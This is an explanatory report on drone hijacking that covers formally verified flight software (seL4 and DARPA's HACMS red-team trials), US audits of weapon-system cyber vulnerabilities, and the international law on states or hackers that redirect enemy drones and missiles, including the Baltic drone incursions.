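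SkyJack shows how cheaply a hacker can take complete control of a drone when the manufacturer has left its control link unsecured. But it worked on one make of toy-like quadcopter more than a decade ago, so it doesn't show how well today's military drones resist takeover.

### What it means to prove that software is secure

Ordinary testing runs a program on a selection of inputs and checks the results. A drone's computer could receive far more messages than anyone could try, and an attacker needs only one that the testers missed. In formal verification, engineers instead write down exactly what the software may do, in a mathematically precise language. They then prove that the code can do nothing else, whatever message arrives, and a separate program checks each step of the proof.

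Testing a system is like measuring the angles of many triangles, while proving a property of it is like proving that the angles of every flat triangle add up to 180 degrees. Suppose a drone must never act on a command unless the sender holds the right secret key. A tester can report that ten million forged commands failed, but a proof covers all forged commands, including kinds nobody has thought of yet.

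The best-known example in this field is seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may read, change or send. According to the survey *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020), seL4's developers proved that its code follows its specification and that it never crashes or performs an unsafe operation.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) puts the verified code at roughly 10,000 lines. Proofs of this kind rule out whole classes of programming errors in small, critical components, but they take a great deal of work. The complete software of a modern drone is much too large to verify this way, so engineers instead prove that its compartments are isolated from one another and accept unproved software inside some of them.

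### The HACMS attackers and the locked compartment

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tried this approach on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from about 2012 to 2017. The aircraft were a modified commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. One group of researchers rebuilt the software, and a separate group, the Red Team, attacked it.

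The Red Team had the design documents, the source code and the builders' own analysis, which is more than an enemy would normally have. It reported the problems it found, and the builders fixed them before the next round. According to DARPA (2025), the attackers could take over the aircraft remotely at the start.

The rebuilt quadcopter carried an extra computer that communicated with the ground station and directed the flight controls. Fisher, the programme's founding manager, describes in *Formal Methods at Scale* how seL4 split this computer into two compartments. One held all the security-critical code, and the other ran the camera on ordinary, unverified software. The Red Team was allowed to put its own code in the camera compartment, so it began the test with access to this computer.

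Darren Cofer, an engineer on the Rockwell Collins-led project, said attackers could still interrupt the camera but could not reach the flight controls or the part that handled encryption and authentication, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017).

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight from a Boeing site in Arizona in which the helicopter flew its route autonomously and the safety pilot never touched the controls. According to DARPA, the Red Team attacked the helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board and failed, and the pilots could not tell the verified software from the ordinary software.

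DARPA also took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2021 and invited attendees to attack it. Gernot (2021), writing for the kernel's developers, reported that the attackers failed completely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how attackers hijacked a quadcopter running conventional software through a flaw in its camera and flew it back to their own base.

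In 2025 DARPA wrote that nobody had yet hacked the verified system. But the agency paid for the system and has reason to promote it, and attackers at a conference have only a few days. The Red Team's failure is better evidence, because its members had years, full documentation and a foothold on board.

Fisher's list of what the HACMS researchers proved closely matches Feaver's two kinds of control. The vehicle was protected against malformed and unauthenticated messages, which is negative control over its commands. It would also act on every authenticated message it received, which is positive control. The researchers proved mathematically part of the obedience that a launching state usually hopes for.

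### What the proofs leave out

The guarantee of positive control applies only to messages that the drone receives. A jammer can block the authorised operator's messages even when the software works as proved, so no proof about software can rule out denial of service.

False sensor data pose a different problem. Software can work exactly as specified and still calculate a false position from a counterfeit satellite signal. According to Aviation Today, the Little Bird could also steer by its own camera, locking on to a point on the ground and circling it. Anyone able to deceive the camera could presumably have changed where the aircraft circled without breaking into the flight computer.

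The proof also does not cover what people do. An intruder who obtains the secret key from a careless or disloyal crew member can send authenticated commands, and the drone will obey them as designed. Nor does the proof prevent an authorised operator from targeting the wrong house.

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) identifies a gap in HACMS, which ensured that commands were authentic and correctly formed. If the message rules permit a correctly formed command that harms the aircraft, the verified software will accept it. The paper also considers a cheaper safeguard, a monitor that watches the drone's behaviour during flight, but describes attacks that threaten both the HACMS approach and a monitor used alone.

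The two compartments raise a problem that hardly mattered in a flight test. HACMS treated the camera as unimportant for security, which is reasonable if the aim is to stop an intruder from flying the aircraft. But the operator of an armed drone chooses targets from the camera's pictures. An intruder confined to the camera compartment might be unable to steer the aircraft but still able to secretly falsify what the operator sees. A designer of an armed drone would have to protect the pictures along with the flight controls, which would mean verifying much more code.

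Few drones have even the original protection. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* notes that the project's verified autopilot has not come into widespread use.

### The successor programme

DARPA is currently trying to change that with a programme called PROVERS. Its tools are meant for ordinary software developers in the defence industry, not for specialists in mathematical proof, according to slides by Collins Aerospace (2024), one of the contractors. The tools are meant to fit into the way those developers already work and let them update a proof when they update the code. The second aim is important because a proof applies to one version of a program, and every update can invalidate part of it.

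The latest published result is modest. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported running mission software for a group of drones on the seL4 kernel, in a simulation that included the real computer hardware. The simulated drones completed an autonomous surveillance mission together. The mission software needed no changes, because the kernel isolated it and controlled everything going in and out.

Protecting existing software without rewriting it would avoid much of the cost. But this was a test of whether the parts worked together, and the team did not present it as a Red Team attack. The isolated software also decides where the drones go. If an intruder corrupted it, the isolation would keep the damage from spreading, but the software could still send harmful orders through the channels it is allowed to use.

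### What auditors found in American weapons

Audits cover the weapons that armed forces are buying, but in much less detail than demonstrations and proofs, which concern a few aircraft that researchers picked. The broadest public audit came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress.

GAO reviewed the Pentagon's security tests from 2012 to 2017. Testers "routinely found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all weapons systems" under development, according to a summary by OODA Loop (2018). In one case, a two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) adds that testers took control "relatively easily" and worked largely undetected.

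GAO did not publicly identify the weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether any were drones. "Full control" of a weapon's computers also doesn't necessarily include the power to fire it. The most important finding for hijacking may be that the testers went unnoticed. If the people in charge of a weapon often can't tell that someone else has gained access to its computers, hidden tampering is realistic, and a lack of reported intrusions is not very reassuring.

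According to FedScoop's *Weapon systems widely vulnerable to hacking, GAO report says*, officials in charge of the weapons believed their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic. They may sometimes have been right, since a tester can have help that an enemy would lack. But the Pentagon had been wrong when it reasoned in much the same way about the Predator's unencrypted video.

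HSToday's *Defense Dept. Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Weapon-Systems Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that GAO thought the known weaknesses were likely only a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested all its programmes and its tests did not reflect the full range of threats.

By March 2021 GAO saw progress but found that some weapons contracts contained no cybersecurity requirements or only unclear ones, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*. Manufacturers are unlikely to add protections that their contracts don't require.

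### The test office's numbers

The Pentagon's independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions and reports to Congress every year. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, covering 2019, warned of a widening gap between the Pentagon's own Red Teams and the hackers of hostile states. In 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio had caused critical disruptions to missions.

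DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) contains the most recent figures. The office judged how well 12 systems would survive enemy action, including cyberattack.

| Period | Systems judged | Survivable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 2016 to 2024 | 132 | 40 | 30 per cent |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 12 | 6 | 50 per cent |

Of the other six systems in 2025, four were not survivable and two were only partly so, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. The improvement on earlier years may not be real. If the true pass rate were still 30 per cent, six or more of twelve systems would pass by chance about one time in eight. That calculation assumes the twelve were a fair sample of all weapons, which they were not.

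"Survivable" is also a broader idea than "safe from hijacking". A system can fail because an attacker could switch it off at a critical moment without taking control of it, and the public figures do not separate this kind of denial from takeover.

DOT&E found testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations. The limitations it highlighted included networks that testers were not allowed to attack. Its initial assessment of the cyber survivability of the MQ-4C Triton, a large naval surveillance drone, is in a classified report. The office also ran events on the weaknesses of military data links, which a hijacker would want to exploit, but did not publish its findings.

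In the office's separate cyber assessments, more than 70 of them in 2025, Red Teams were finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. This could be because defences had improved or because the Red Teams had fallen behind, as the 2019 warning suggested. DOT&E itself asked for more resources for the Red Teams.

Nine of the assessments tested physical security. Teams entered or probed military facilities and found weaknesses at several that could have enabled a cyberattack. A ground station's security therefore depends on controlling physical access as well as on its software.

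### Fewer testers for faster weapons

Audit figures from the next few years may be harder to interpret. According to DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*, a new Pentagon policy required test planning to begin at the same time as a weapons programme and to allow time for correcting faults. In May 2025 the Pentagon began cutting the office that oversees this work. Its civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

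GAO examined the consequences between January and June 2026 and concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" the office can provide (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). The office had also shortened the list of programmes it oversees for several reasons, according to GAO (2026). Defense News found that only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the Pentagon's fast route for developing weapons were on that list.

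The fast route skips many of the usual steps and is supposed to take no more than five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) valued the 23 most expensive programmes on it at $49 billion or more. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technology. The ordinary route now takes more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, which gives attackers plenty of time to improve.

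Neither a slow nor a fast procurement programme is obviously safer against hijackers. A slow one may field a data link designed for the threats of a decade earlier, while a fast one may field a modern link that no independent team has tried to hack. If DOT&E reports fewer cyber weaknesses in 2027, that may be because fewer people were looking for them.

### How the tests compare with the incidents

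No public test shows an intruder doing everything that the hypothetical strike would require.

| Test | Camera picture | Steering | Weapon release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2012 | No | Limited | No weapon involved |
| SkyJack, 2013 | Yes | Yes | No weapon involved |
| HACMS, conventional quadcopter | Broke in through the camera | Yes | No weapon involved |
| HACMS, verified quadcopter | Could interrupt it | No | No weapon involved |
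| Weapons in GAO's 2018 audit | Not public | Full control of one unnamed system | Not public |

The tests also don't measure the chance of a hijack in war. That chance depends on how many drones fly, how many opponents try to take them over, how often they get close enough or far enough into the system to have a chance, and how often they then succeed. Tests mostly provide evidence about that final step, under conditions that can be easier or harder for the attacker than combat. A Red Team may start with the source code, while an enemy may have a captured drone to take apart, as Iran did, and as much time as it likes. A proof can reduce the chance of a hijack by one route to practically zero, but an enemy who finds that route closed will try another.

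Test results and incidents match most closely on satellite navigation. The Texas team showed that false signals could push an unprotected drone off course, and officials have offered such spoofing as one of the main explanations for the Ukrainian drones that strayed into the Baltic states. But forcing a drone downwards in ideal conditions is very different from guiding one to a particular fuel depot in Latvia, so the test does little to support the claim that Russia chose where the drones came down.

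The evidence conflicts most on takeovers. Auditors found American weapons easy to break into, but there is no publicly confirmed case of an intruder hijacking an armed drone and using it to strike someone. Secrecy probably explains part of the difference, as does the finding that intruders often go unnoticed. The audited weapons were also still in development, and the Pentagon may have fixed some faults before fielding them.

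A simpler explanation, that an army can stop a drone without hijacking it, probably accounts for more. Jamming requires no knowledge of the drone's software and works against many drones at once, and a unit defending an oil port has little use for a stolen aircraft. Hijacking would appeal more to an opponent who wanted the drone intact or wanted another state to be blamed for a strike.

If that is right, the tests have focused on the less common danger. In its weapons tests, DOT&E uses cyber attacks more often than jamming and other electromagnetic interference, but most of the explained incidents seem to have involved such interference. DOT&E says its test ranges need more, and more varied, equipment to imitate the jammers a capable enemy would use against satellite navigation and data links.

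## The law on a party that redirects an enemy's weapon

A defender who pushes an enemy's drone or missile off course may have to answer for whatever it hits instead. The two most relevant bodies of law are international humanitarian law (also called the law of armed conflict), which limits how the parties to a war may fight, and the law of state responsibility, which covers when a state has broken an obligation to another state and what it then owes. Under humanitarian law, much depends on whether the defender's interference was an "attack", but a defender can be responsible under the law of state responsibility without having attacked anybody.

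### What counts as an attack

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Several of the main protections for civilians, including the bans on targeting them and on causing them excessive incidental harm, apply only to attacks. Because the definition includes defensive violence, these rules bind a state that sends a missile back, even though the enemy fired first. An "armed attack", the UN Charter's term for what entitles a state to use force in self-defence, is a different concept.

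An act can be violent because of its effects, even if it consists of typing commands. According to *Scenario 27* in the online Cyber Law Toolkit of CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, lawyers widely accept that a cyber operation is an attack if its planners can reasonably expect it to injure people or damage objects. They agree less on what the planners must have had in mind. CCDCOE holds that, at a minimum, people have attacked if they consciously launch an act knowing its violent effects, whatever they hoped to achieve. It rejects a purely factual test, under which it is enough that force hit somebody. It also rejects requiring a motive of harming the enemy, because almost anyone could then deny having attacked by claiming some other purpose. It leaves open whether recklessness or negligence would be enough.

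Taking over a weapon can therefore be a new attack, because the intruder decides to use its force on a different target from the one the launching state chose. In the hypothetical strike, the intruder studied the building and fired, which easily meets the minimum. The case is clearer for a drone than for the missiles in CCDCOE's scenario. A missile in flight will come down somewhere, so someone who seizes it can only choose where. Remotely piloted aircraft are normally recoverable, according to the *Oslo Manual on Select Topics of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Dinstein and Dahl, 2020), so a hijacker could simply land the drone.

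Dinstein and Dahl write that causing a temporary loss of function, for example by jamming, generally isn't an attack, although it can form part of one if the aim is to make an aircraft crash. For an operation to count as an attack, Denmark, Israel and Peru require physical damage, while France, Germany and Japan also include disabling the target. On the first view, a hijacker who lands a drone intact has probably not attacked it, because he has damaged nothing. On the second, the answer depends on whether a drone that works perfectly for somebody else has lost its function.

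### A missile redirected by its owner

CCDCOE tests the definition on four incidents in an imaginary war. State A has networked missiles, and State B has a military team skilled at finding weaknesses in A's systems. In the first incident, which involves no intruder, A fires at a building it believes is a military target, then learns that civilians live there and are inside. It diverts the missile to an empty car park nearby, a tactic soldiers call "shift cold".

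CCDCOE concludes that A cancelled one attack and began another. Humanitarian law treats any object that isn't a military objective as civilian, and nothing in the facts makes the car park one. A therefore appears to have broken the ban on attacking civilian objects by redirecting the weapon to the car park, even though this saved the people in the building.

Other lawyers have tried to avoid this result. Michael Schmitt and Matthew King suggested that a shift cold might just continue the original attack, because the aircraft, the weapon and the personnel in control stay the same. CCDCOE objects that this leaves out the new decision, and that the same reasoning would cover an attacker who diverted a missile towards more civilians. Adil Haque proposed counting the diversion as a cancellation if the attacker's only aim is to spare civilians. CCDCOE replies that this brings motive back into the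 definition.

These objections are reasonable, but CCDCOE's own conclusion is hard to accept. A had a duty to call off the strike and apparently broke the law in the way it did so. CCDCOE admits the conflict and mentions two possible solutions, a defence for the attacker or a narrower notion of a civilian object, but develops neither. A hijacker would gain little from the rival theories, because Schmitt and King's argument depends on the same personnel staying in control, and a hijack replaces them.

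### A missile sent back at the attacker's civilians

In the second incident, A fires at a military objective in B, and B expects the strike to kill and injure civilians. B hacks into the missile's network, takes control and sends the missile to a civilian neighbourhood in A. CCDCOE finds that B launched a new attack and violated the ban on directing attacks against civilians. B knew, or could clearly foresee, that redirecting the missile would harm people on the enemy's side, and it makes no difference that B was the original target.

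B's best defence comes from Article 58(c) of the same treaty, which requires each party to take "necessary precautions" to protect civilians under its control. Lawyers have traditionally understood precautions as things a state does beforehand, such as building shelters. Van Benthem (2021), in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces*, considered whether the duty might also cover redirecting a missile in flight. If it does, B seems to have had conflicting duties to redirect the missile and not to redirect it. Van Benthem and CCDCOE both avoid this contradiction by reasoning that Article 58 requires only what is feasible, and that an action that would break another rule is not feasible. CCDCOE draws on van Benthem's article, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

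The conclusion is convincing on these facts because B chose to hit a neighbourhood. The case is harder if B sends the missile to an empty field in A. A field that isn't a military objective is legally civilian, so by the reasoning about the car park, B would still have attacked a civilian object. If B dropped the missile in an empty field of its own, it would not have carried out an attack, because it would have done no violence to the adversary. B would therefore have a legal reason to bring the missile down on its own territory, where it may be closer to the civilians B was trying to protect.

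### A missile that crashes while both sides contest it

In the third incident, A again fires a missile at a military objective in B. B's hackers try to take over its guidance system, A fights to keep control, and the missile crashes in a neighbourhood in B with no sign of military objectives. An independent investigation can't establish who controlled the missile at the last moment when anyone could have prevented the crash.

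CCDCOE counts A's launch as an attack, because an attack doesn't have to reach its target. B's hack was not an attack, because interfering with a missile over its own territory did not direct violence against the adversary. B still had a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians, which covers all military operations, and Article 58(c) may apply as well. If B could predict that its hacking would put its own people at greater risk, it bears some responsibility for the harm. CCDCOE also raises the possibility that A broke the law by leaving its missile open to hackers.

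CCDCOE reaches a firmer conclusion under human rights law, finding that B violated the right to life of those who died. A war does not suspend that right, and a state must protect people under its jurisdiction from foreseeable threats. B created a danger by hacking into a missile without making sure it could control it.

This conclusion seems hasty. On the same facts, CCDCOE says only that B might have broken humanitarian law. No defender can guarantee that hacking, jamming or an interceptor will work, so a rule that required certainty would make most attempts to stop a missile unlawful. A fairer test would compare the risk of interfering with the risk of doing nothing, and the scenario doesn't specify how many civilians the missile would have killed at its original target.

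Dinstein and Dahl are more cautious, writing that if two adversaries contest a weapon and it crashes and harms civilians, responsibility "may be impossible to attribute to either of them". CCDCOE cites this view but prefers that of the lawyer William Boothby, who thinks the balance of responsibility depends on the circumstances. Boothby's approach has the advantage of making B's responsibility depend on what B could foresee when it began to interfere, rather than on who was in control at the last moment. Investigators may be able to find out what B could foresee from its orders and records.

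### A missile nudged onto the defender's own civilians

In the fourth incident, A aims a missile at a civilian neighbourhood in B because of flawed intelligence, although it had the means to identify the target properly. B doesn't know about the mistake and assumes the missile will hit a military objective. B's hackers redirect it slightly, towards the same neighbourhood, and their commander tells them that B will then be able to accuse A of a war crime. The missile kills and injures civilians. Investigators can't determine whether it would have done more or less harm without the hack.

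B took control of a weapon and knowingly sent it towards civilians. CCDCOE accepts that this normally makes someone responsible for a weapon, but finds that B did not carry out an "attack", because the definition requires violence "against the adversary" and B directed the missile at people under its own control. CCDCOE bases this reading on a commentary published by the International Committee of the Red Cross. It concludes that B clearly violated the right to life instead.

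A may escape responsibility too. It probably failed to do everything feasible to verify its target, but the harm came from B's redirection. CCDCOE finds hints in the legal literature that a careless attacker violates the rule on precautions only if harm results. On that view, A can't be held responsible for breaking the rule, even though its missile would have hit civilians if B had done nothing.

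The literal reading is defensible, because humanitarian law developed mainly to restrain what each side does to the other. But this reading leaves a large gap. Two states sent the same missile towards the same families, one carelessly and one on purpose, yet neither may be responsible for the deaths under the central rules on attacks. Human rights law fills part of the gap, though its wording differs from treaty to treaty. One could also argue that B acted against its adversary, since the purpose of the killing was to incriminate A. But the definition concerns the violence itself, which fell on B's own population.

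The result also applies to the hypothetical strike. The launching state's drone was watching a road, which in a war could easily be in the intruder's own country. If the intruder belonged to that country's forces and fired at a building there, the strike would not be an attack in the sense of Article 49. It would be an attack if the building were on the launching state's side, even though the intruder would have chosen the target and fired in both cases.

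### The rule on whoever takes control

CCDCOE cites the commentary to Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual for the principle that someone who takes over a weapon answers for what it does. As Dinstein and Dahl present the rule, a person who seizes control of a remotely piloted or autonomous weapon assumes responsibility for its later use "in accordance with the degree and the duration of the control exercised". The rule concerns the individual, but if that person acts on behalf of a state, the state is responsible as well.

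The words "degree" and "duration" make the rule useful for partial takeovers. Hackers who gain complete control must obey the same rules as any other attacker, including those on distinguishing civilians from military targets and on taking precautions. Hackers who only interfere with the enemy's use of the weapon still answer for the consequences if they knowingly direct it at a target, or a category of targets, of their choice, or if they intend it to hit civilians. Interference that foreseeably makes the enemy's own attacks indiscriminate is likely to conflict with the duties of constant care and protection.

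Under Rule 45, responsibility depends on who steers the weapon, whether or not anybody authorised them to do so. Authority does affect who may attack at all. In a war between states, according to Dinstein and Dahl, a remotely piloted aircraft may carry out attacks only if it qualifies as a military aircraft. A state's armed forces must operate it, it must carry that state's markings if it is large enough, and the people controlling it must be under military discipline. A lone hacker fails most of these conditions. An enemy air force could meet the condition on discipline, but the aircraft would carry the wrong state's markings. A hijacker can therefore be fully responsible for a strike that he had no right to carry out with that drone, whatever the target was.

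A civilian hacker may also lose protection from attack. Under the manual, cyber activity meant to cause death or damage directly to one side may count as taking a direct part in hostilities, and civilians lose that protection for as long as they take part.

Rule 45 has less authority than its wording suggests. The manual isn't binding. Fifteen experts, acting in a personal capacity, adopted its rules by consensus. A smaller drafting committee is solely responsible for the commentary, which contains both the passage that CCDCOE cites and the remark about contested weapons. The manual is meant to restate existing law without adding to it, but the commentary to Rule 45 cites only Additional Protocol I. It cites no court case or state practice, which is understandable given the lack of confirmed cases. Most courts would probably arrive at the same rule, but no state seems to have had to test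 it.

### Russia's responsibility for the Baltic diversions

Most of the drones that went astray in 2026 fell on countries that were not at war. When a Ukrainian drone exploded at the Latvian oil depot, Latvia was not Russia's adversary in the ordinary sense, so Russian interference does not fit the definition of an attack well. In *Ukrainian drone incursions into Baltic states, Russian electronic warfare countermeasures*, an article for the online journal Just Security, Schmitt and Klonowska (2026) instead apply the law of state responsibility. Under that law, a state is responsible for conduct that is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

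Legal attribution means treating conduct as a state's own, which is separate from technically identifying who was behind a signal. The conduct of a state's armed forces is always the state's own. Schmitt and Klonowska think Russian military units almost certainly did the spoofing or jamming. They attribute the effects to Russia, whether or not it wanted them, because the drones would not have strayed without Russia's actions. They call the drones' Ukrainian origin "legally irrelevant", and in their discussion of force it likewise makes no difference that Russia would have used somebody else's weapon.

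The first obligation Schmitt and Klonowska consider is respect for sovereignty, which includes a state's control of its own airspace. A state can violate it without meaning to. Under the commentary to the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, only the act matters unless a particular rule requires intent. Schmitt and Klonowska conclude that Russia "irrefutably" violated the sovereignty of the Baltic states, and that the damage made the violation worse. They extend this to a case in which jamming forced a drone to rely on AI and the AI mistook a Latvian oil terminal for a Russian one. Russia would still be responsible if its interference remained a significant element in the chain of causes, even if nobody could have foreseen the result.

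They also rule out three excuses. A state can't plead an irresistible event, known as force majeure, if its own conduct contributed to the situation. It can't plead necessity if it seriously damages another state's essential interests, or if it helped to create the emergency, as Russia did by invading Ukraine. It can't plead self-defence against Ukrainian strikes that are themselves lawful self-defence.

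Schmitt and Klonowska's conclusion is better understood as conditional. If Russian interference pushed a drone into Latvia, Russia violated Latvia's sovereignty, and nobody has to prove what the operator of the transmitter wanted. "Irrefutable" is too strong for any particular drone, because the argument needs Russian interference to have caused the drone to stray, and Estonia's defence minister listed human or technical error among the possible causes. If a drone crossed the border because someone in Ukraine had entered the wrong settings, Russia would not be responsible on this reasoning.

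### Whether a use of force needs intent

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the "use of force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". Accusing a government of this is much more serious than accusing it of violating sovereignty. Schmitt and Klonowska think the damage to the Latvian tanks and the Estonian chimney was serious enough to count as a use of force. They lean, less firmly, towards including incursions by armed drones that damaged nothing. The International Court of Justice treated American reconnaissance flights over Nicaragua only as a violation of sovereignty, but those aircraft were not there to attack.

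They see intent as the main difficulty, because force "against" a state implies some purpose, and governments have generally not treated stray munitions or navigational errors as uses of force. If the diversions were an unintended result of Russia defending its ports, Russia has a plausible case that it did not use force against the Baltic states. But they argue that if Russia knew, or should have known, that its interference was likely to send armed drones across the border, and took no precautions and gave no warnings, its disregard could be treated as equivalent to purpose.

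The facts don't show which case applies. Ukraine's foreign ministry claims to have intelligence that Russia deliberately diverts the drones, according to The Star's *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). But an analysis published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, attributes most of the drift to Russian defensive measures.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state can break the prohibition on the use of force without intending to. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, argues from state practice that it can, although he acknowledges that most commentators require intent. Marko Milanovic also sees strong reasons for such an objective standard, but Christian Henderson considers intent essential. Erin Pobjie finds that the text of Article 2(4) strongly suggests that the action must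 be intended, but neither requires nor excludes an intended effect.

Pobjie's distinction is the most helpful one for a diverted drone. A Russian unit that switches on a spoofing transmitter intends to do so, and probably intends the drone to miss the port, but it may not intend anything to happen in Latvia. If an intended action is enough, the unit's ignorance of where the drone went is no defence. But the action must presumably also be a use of force, and it isn't obvious that sending a false navigation signal to an enemy's drone is force against Latvia before the drone gets there.

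Van Benthem and Schmitt (2026) reviewed the arguments in *Drones over Europe* after a Russian attack drone hit a block of flats in the Romanian town of Galați on 29 May, injuring two people. Romania's president suggested that Ukrainian air defences had probably hit the drone and changed its course. The roles were roughly the reverse of those in the Baltic incidents, since here the defender was Ukraine.

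Van Benthem and Schmitt conclude that the law is unclear. The word "against" suggests that purpose is required. So does a judgment of the International Court of Justice in a case between Iran and the United States, which observed that a missile launched from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at a specific ship. However, the judgment concerned an "armed attack", which may require more than a use of force does, and some lawyers have criticised the court's reasoning. If the same reasoning applied to diversions, a state that pushed drones westwards without being able to choose their targets would have a good argument that it had not carried out an armed attack.

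State practice is just as ambiguous. When a Ukrainian air defence missile crashed in Poland in 2022, NATO's secretary-general said it was not Ukraine's fault and Russia was responsible because of its war. No state had accused Russia of an illegal use of force over Galați when van Benthem and Schmitt wrote. But governments may keep quiet to avoid escalation, so their silence isn't good evidence of their legal views. Some governments' positions on cyber operations seem to allow foreseeable harm to count. Australia, for example, considers the "intended or reasonably expected" consequences.

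Van Benthem and Schmitt doubt whether foreseeability should be enough. Russia and Ukraine know that their defences sometimes send enemy drones into other countries. If that knowledge were enough, each might be using force against its neighbours every time it defended itself near a border, even when no drone strayed. Schmitt had been more willing to rely on foreseeability in the article on the Baltic states. The two positions are compatible, because consciously disregarding a likely result is worse than being aware of a small risk, but a court would have to draw a line somewhere between the two.

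The United States treats every use of force as an armed attack, which entitles the victim to respond with force. On that view, an objective standard would let Latvia respond militarily to an accident. Van Benthem and Schmitt are probably right to prefer caution, especially since a state that suffers damage can still demand compensation under other rules.

### Neutrality and foreseeable harm

The law of neutrality protects states that are not parties to a war, and a Hague Convention of 1907 makes their territory inviolable. Schmitt and Klonowska have no doubt that deliberately diverting a drone into the Baltic states would violate neutrality. For unintended diversions, they draw on the Tallinn Manual, a study of the law on cyber operations that Schmitt edited. Its experts agreed that a warring state does not violate neutrality if nobody could have foreseen the effects on neutral territory.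 If the effects were foreseeable, the warring state's interest in fighting effectively must be weighed against the neutral state's interest in being left alone.

By May 2026 Russian operators must have known the risk, since several drones had already strayed in March. Schmitt and Klonowska find that Russia violated neutrality, but they admit that the balance is close, because protecting a port from air attack is also an important interest. They would like to know whether Russia had other ways of defending it. A Russian lawyer would dispute that these states are neutral, because Dinstein and Dahl describe a duty of impartiality on neutral states and the Baltic governments openly support Ukraine. This objection doesn't affect the finding on sovereignty, which doesn't depend on neutrality.

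Schmitt and Klonowska argue that if Russia diverted the drones across the border to cause harm, an armed conflict would exist between Russia and the state the drones hit, however brief the violence. Latvia would then be Russia's adversary, and the rules on attacks would apply to the strike on the depot. An accident would probably not start an armed conflict, because the accepted test requires a "resort" to armed force, which suggests a purpose.

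The table shows how the answers change with what Russia knew and wanted, assuming that Russian interference caused a drone to damage something in a Baltic state.

| Rule | Russia intended the harm | Russia could foresee the harm but did not intend it | Nobody could have foreseen the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Neutrality | Violated | Probably violated | Not violated |
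| Use of force, as Schmitt and Klonowska read it | Violated | Violated if Russia consciously disregarded the risk | Probably not violated |
| Use of force, on an objective standard | Violated | Violated | Violated, unless the causal link is too weak |
| Start of an armed conflict | Yes | Probably not | No |

### Responsibility where nobody chose the target

The sovereignty line is the same in every column because that rule depends on causation. For state responsibility, it matters more whose conduct caused the harm than who held the controls. If Russian spoofing sent a drone into Latvia and it exploded wherever it came down, Russia would owe Latvia reparation even though no human picked the place. That holds whether a hijack is read as a transfer of human control or as a loss of it.

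Under Rule 45, an individual hacker without complete control is responsible for the consequences mainly if they direct the weapon at a chosen target or intend it to hit civilians. The soldier who ran the transmitter may have done neither. A state can therefore be responsible for a diversion even when no person is criminally liable, which partly closes the responsibility gap. Latvia could demand compensation and take countermeasures, which are non-forcible steps, otherwise unlawful, to make Russia stop and pay. But somebody injured at the depot would have no individual to put on trial and would depend on a government to bring the claim.

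More than one state can also be a cause of an incursion. If interference diverted the drones, they would not have strayed into Latvia without it, but they also would not have been in the air if Ukraine had not launched them. If a state can violate sovereignty without intending to, Ukraine's good intentions towards Latvia are not a complete answer either.

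## What the state that lost control still answers for

An intruder who takes over a drone answers for what they do with it, but the people who designed, bought and launched it also made decisions, some of them years earlier. Owning the drone does not by itself make the launching state responsible for the strike. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state answers for its own organs and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A hostile hacker is in neither group, so the launching state answers only for its own failures.

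The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the Corfu Channel case, which it decided in 1949. Two British destroyers had hit mines in Albanian waters, and the court never found out who had laid them. It held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned anybody. A state that launches a drone with a known security flaw likewise knows that someone else might use it to kill people. But Albania had a fairly clear duty to warn ships in its own waters, and it is much less clear how far a state must go to keep hackers out of its weapons.

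### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A United Nations transcript records that Türkiye told the Geneva experts in September 2026 that each state would carry out such reviews according to its own obligations.

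The article does not mention security, and there is a respectable argument for leaving it out of the review. The review concerns how the state itself expects to use the weapon. According to the Red Cross commentary on the protocol, a state need not foresee every possible misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon. A hijacker's strike is far outside the state's intended use.

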